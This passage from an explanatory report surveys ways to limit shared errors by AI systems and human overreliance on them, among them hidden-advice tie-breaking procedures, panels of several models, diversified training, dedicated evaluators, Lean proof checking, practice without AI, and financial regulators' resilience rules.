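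Prompts that only tell people to think have a poor record. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge plans and drafts written by an AI, some with planted errors. Some people first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, what would happen if a step changed, or both. None of these groups accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who got no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but after they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who answered them judged the work correctly less often than people who got no questions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

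### Keeping the AI's answer hidden

*Beyond AI advice* tests a stricter procedure, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and they all err independently. The procedure is then right with probability

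*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right, and in the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. For the hospital whose doctors read 80 percent of X-rays correctly and whose software reads 90 percent correctly, the procedure gives the right answer 92.8 percent of the time. The second doctor reads only 26 of every 100 X-rays. With doctors of this accuracy, the procedure is more accurate than the software alone as long as the software is right less than about 94 percent of the time.

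The researchers tested the idea on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines. They simulated the procedure by pairing answers that people had given without AI. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice. Its main drawback is that it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

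When the AI was wrong, though, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people with advice and 17 points worse than people alone, because the AI's answer counts as a vote, and a wrong answer from it prevails unless both people are right. In the hospital, both are right only 64 percent of the time, while a single doctor working alone would be right 80 percent of the time. The procedure therefore improves average accuracy but gives more influence to a fault in a widely used AI. It also creates a record, so if a hospital's doctors and software suddenly start to disagree more often, somebody can investigate.

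### Asking several models

Consulting several models responds to premise 2, that the systems err alike. It works well against outages if the models don't depend on the same data center, but much less well against wrong answers. Suppose three models each get 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are as closely related as Li and Hai typically found for open-weight models from different families. Under Li and Hai's statistical model, the majority is wrong on 17 percent of questions, compared with 20 percent for one model and 10 percent for three independent ones. With an unlimited number of models whose errors are this closely related, the majority would still be wrong 14 percent of the time, so the first three provide about half of the possible improvement.

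The panel is more useful for showing which answers to check. In the same calculation, the three models agree on about 70 percent of questions and are wrong on 9 percent of those. When they split, the majority is wrong 35 percent of the time. Someone who used one model and checked every question on which the three disagreed would examine 30 percent of the questions and find about two thirds of that model's errors.

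When approving a faulty computer program does more harm than rejecting a sound one, it makes sense for a panel to require more than a simple majority for approval. Li and Hai reduced the harm from errors in their committees by about 13 percent by choosing the number of votes this way, even when they assumed that the models erred independently. The reduction rose to about 16 percent when they allowed for the measured correlations.

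People who see several AIs' answers separately may not use them well. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict strangers' incomes, criminal reoffending and interest in a second date, with advice from one, three or five AIs. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 percent of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so a panel of chatbots might affect people differently.

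### Training models to err differently

Developers could also try to make the models' errors less alike. Cohen and colleagues study this mathematically for models that sort cases into two categories. Suppose a model trained on a random sample has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a particular person. If three models learn from three separate samples, the chance that they all misjudge that person is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, but training them takes three times as much data.

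Their other approach trains every model on the same data with fresh random choices. It requires a replicable method, which means that if the random choices stay the same, the model nearly always makes the same prediction about a person whatever sample it learns from. This sounds like a recipe for sameness. But if the sample hardly matters, most errors must come from the random choices, so making new ones gives the next model a new chance to be right. Let *q* be the chance that one model misjudges the person, and *r* the chance that two samples lead to different predictions. If *q* is below one half, the chance that *k* models all misjudge the person is at most

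(2*q* + √*r*)^*k*

for all but a share √*r* of samples. With *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.01 and three models, the limit is 2.7 percent, and it holds for at least 90 percent of samples. Replicable methods need so much data that Cohen and colleagues think separate samples are usually the better choice.

These are theorems, and nobody has shown that they carry over to chatbots. Training models on separate samples also doesn't help if every sample contains the same mistake. Models trained on different biology textbooks from 1950 would all have learned the wrong number of human chromosomes. There is also a commercial obstacle, since a company that tried to differ from its rivals by training on only a third of the available text would probably have a worse product.

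### Someone whose only job is to check

Having an evaluator, as some of Hutchins's ships did, addresses premise 4, that other means of catching errors grow weaker. The closest equivalent among AI agents is one agent in charge of the whole system's safety. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, this helped more reliably than having the agents review one another's work.

A person in this position may still miss errors. After the essays, Su and colleagues asked all 398 participants to judge AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that it didn't support. Participants could consult the sources and worked without AI, yet they recognized only 49 percent of the flawed passages. One such evaluator is still far better than none, but provides little protection alone.

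It helps to choose an accurate evaluator. In *Beyond AI advice*, when the evaluator who broke ties came from the most accurate third of people, the least accurate third did 17 points better than with AI advice, and the most accurate third did nearly 6 points better. When the evaluator came from the least accurate third, everyone did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could save its senior doctors for disputed cases. But they would have to judge each case afresh, because an evaluator who asks the same chatbot whether its answer is right adds very little.

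### Checks that ignore the model's opinion

If a wrong answer can't pass a test, it doesn't matter how many models would have given it. Mathematics has the strictest such tests. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, any two corners of a polyhedron (a flat-sided shape like the cube, in any number of dimensions) are joined by a path along the edges whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of sides. In November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof found by AI. The mathematician Gil Kalai, who had worked on the problem for decades, announced the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

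The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks proofs. A person or an AI must first write the argument in a formal language in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean rejects the whole proof if any step breaks a rule, however persuasive it sounds in English. Mathematicians can therefore accept the result without trusting the AI that found it.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, because Lean can't. That takes much less work than checking the proof. A bug in Lean could also mislead everyone who relies on it by letting a false proof through, so programmers have written separate programs that recheck the proofs it accepts.

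Running a piece of code or looking up a court decision is a weaker check of the same kind. These checks are most useful when they take less effort than the task itself. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than working it out.

Many questions groups argue about have no such test. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. No program can determine whether a country should adopt a four-day workweek, but people can check whether a trial exists and reported the figures a chatbot attributes to it. Such checks would expose the misreported evidence in Su and colleagues' passages, but not the conclusions that went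 beyond the evidence. Shared errors are therefore likely to last longest in matters of interpretation and policy, where voters and officials have the least to check against.

### Practicing without AI

Regular work without AI also addresses premise 4 and prepares people for outages. It keeps skills in use and shows whether they are slipping. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) used a simple test of this kind, in which people practiced fractions with an AI assistant and then solved problems without it. During practice, some of them got feedback meant to make them more aware of their own thinking, and the feedback reduced their reliance on the assistant.

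A clinic could measure its doctors' unaided skill by switching off its colonoscopy software on one day in ten. If doctors find growths in 30 percent of examinations without the software and 35 percent with it, the average would fall only to 34.5 percent. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in unaided performance from 30 to 25 percent, the clinic would need about 1,250 examinations without the software before the fall and as many after it. A clinic that does 2,000 examinations a year would take more than six years to collect each set, so clinics would have to pool their results.

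### What financial regulators ask of banks

Financial regulators have gone further than most in planning for the loss of a technology supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to maintain tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. They must also consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. In November 2025, European supervisors published their first list of suppliers critical enough for direct oversight. The 19 companies included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

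An exit plan protects a bank if its AI supplier has an outage or goes out of business. It does little to protect against wrong answers, because a bank has no reason to leave a supplier whose model seems to be working, and the replacement may make the same mistakes.

Regulators know about this second danger. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a report on monitoring AI that covered both dependence on a few suppliers and similar behavior across firms. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked good data.

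In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests, in which firms work out how they would cope with an imagined shock. Such a test could include a scenario in which a supplier fails and banks have to manage without it. To cover shared errors, it would also need a scenario in which many banks' models run normally but are all wrong about the same loans.
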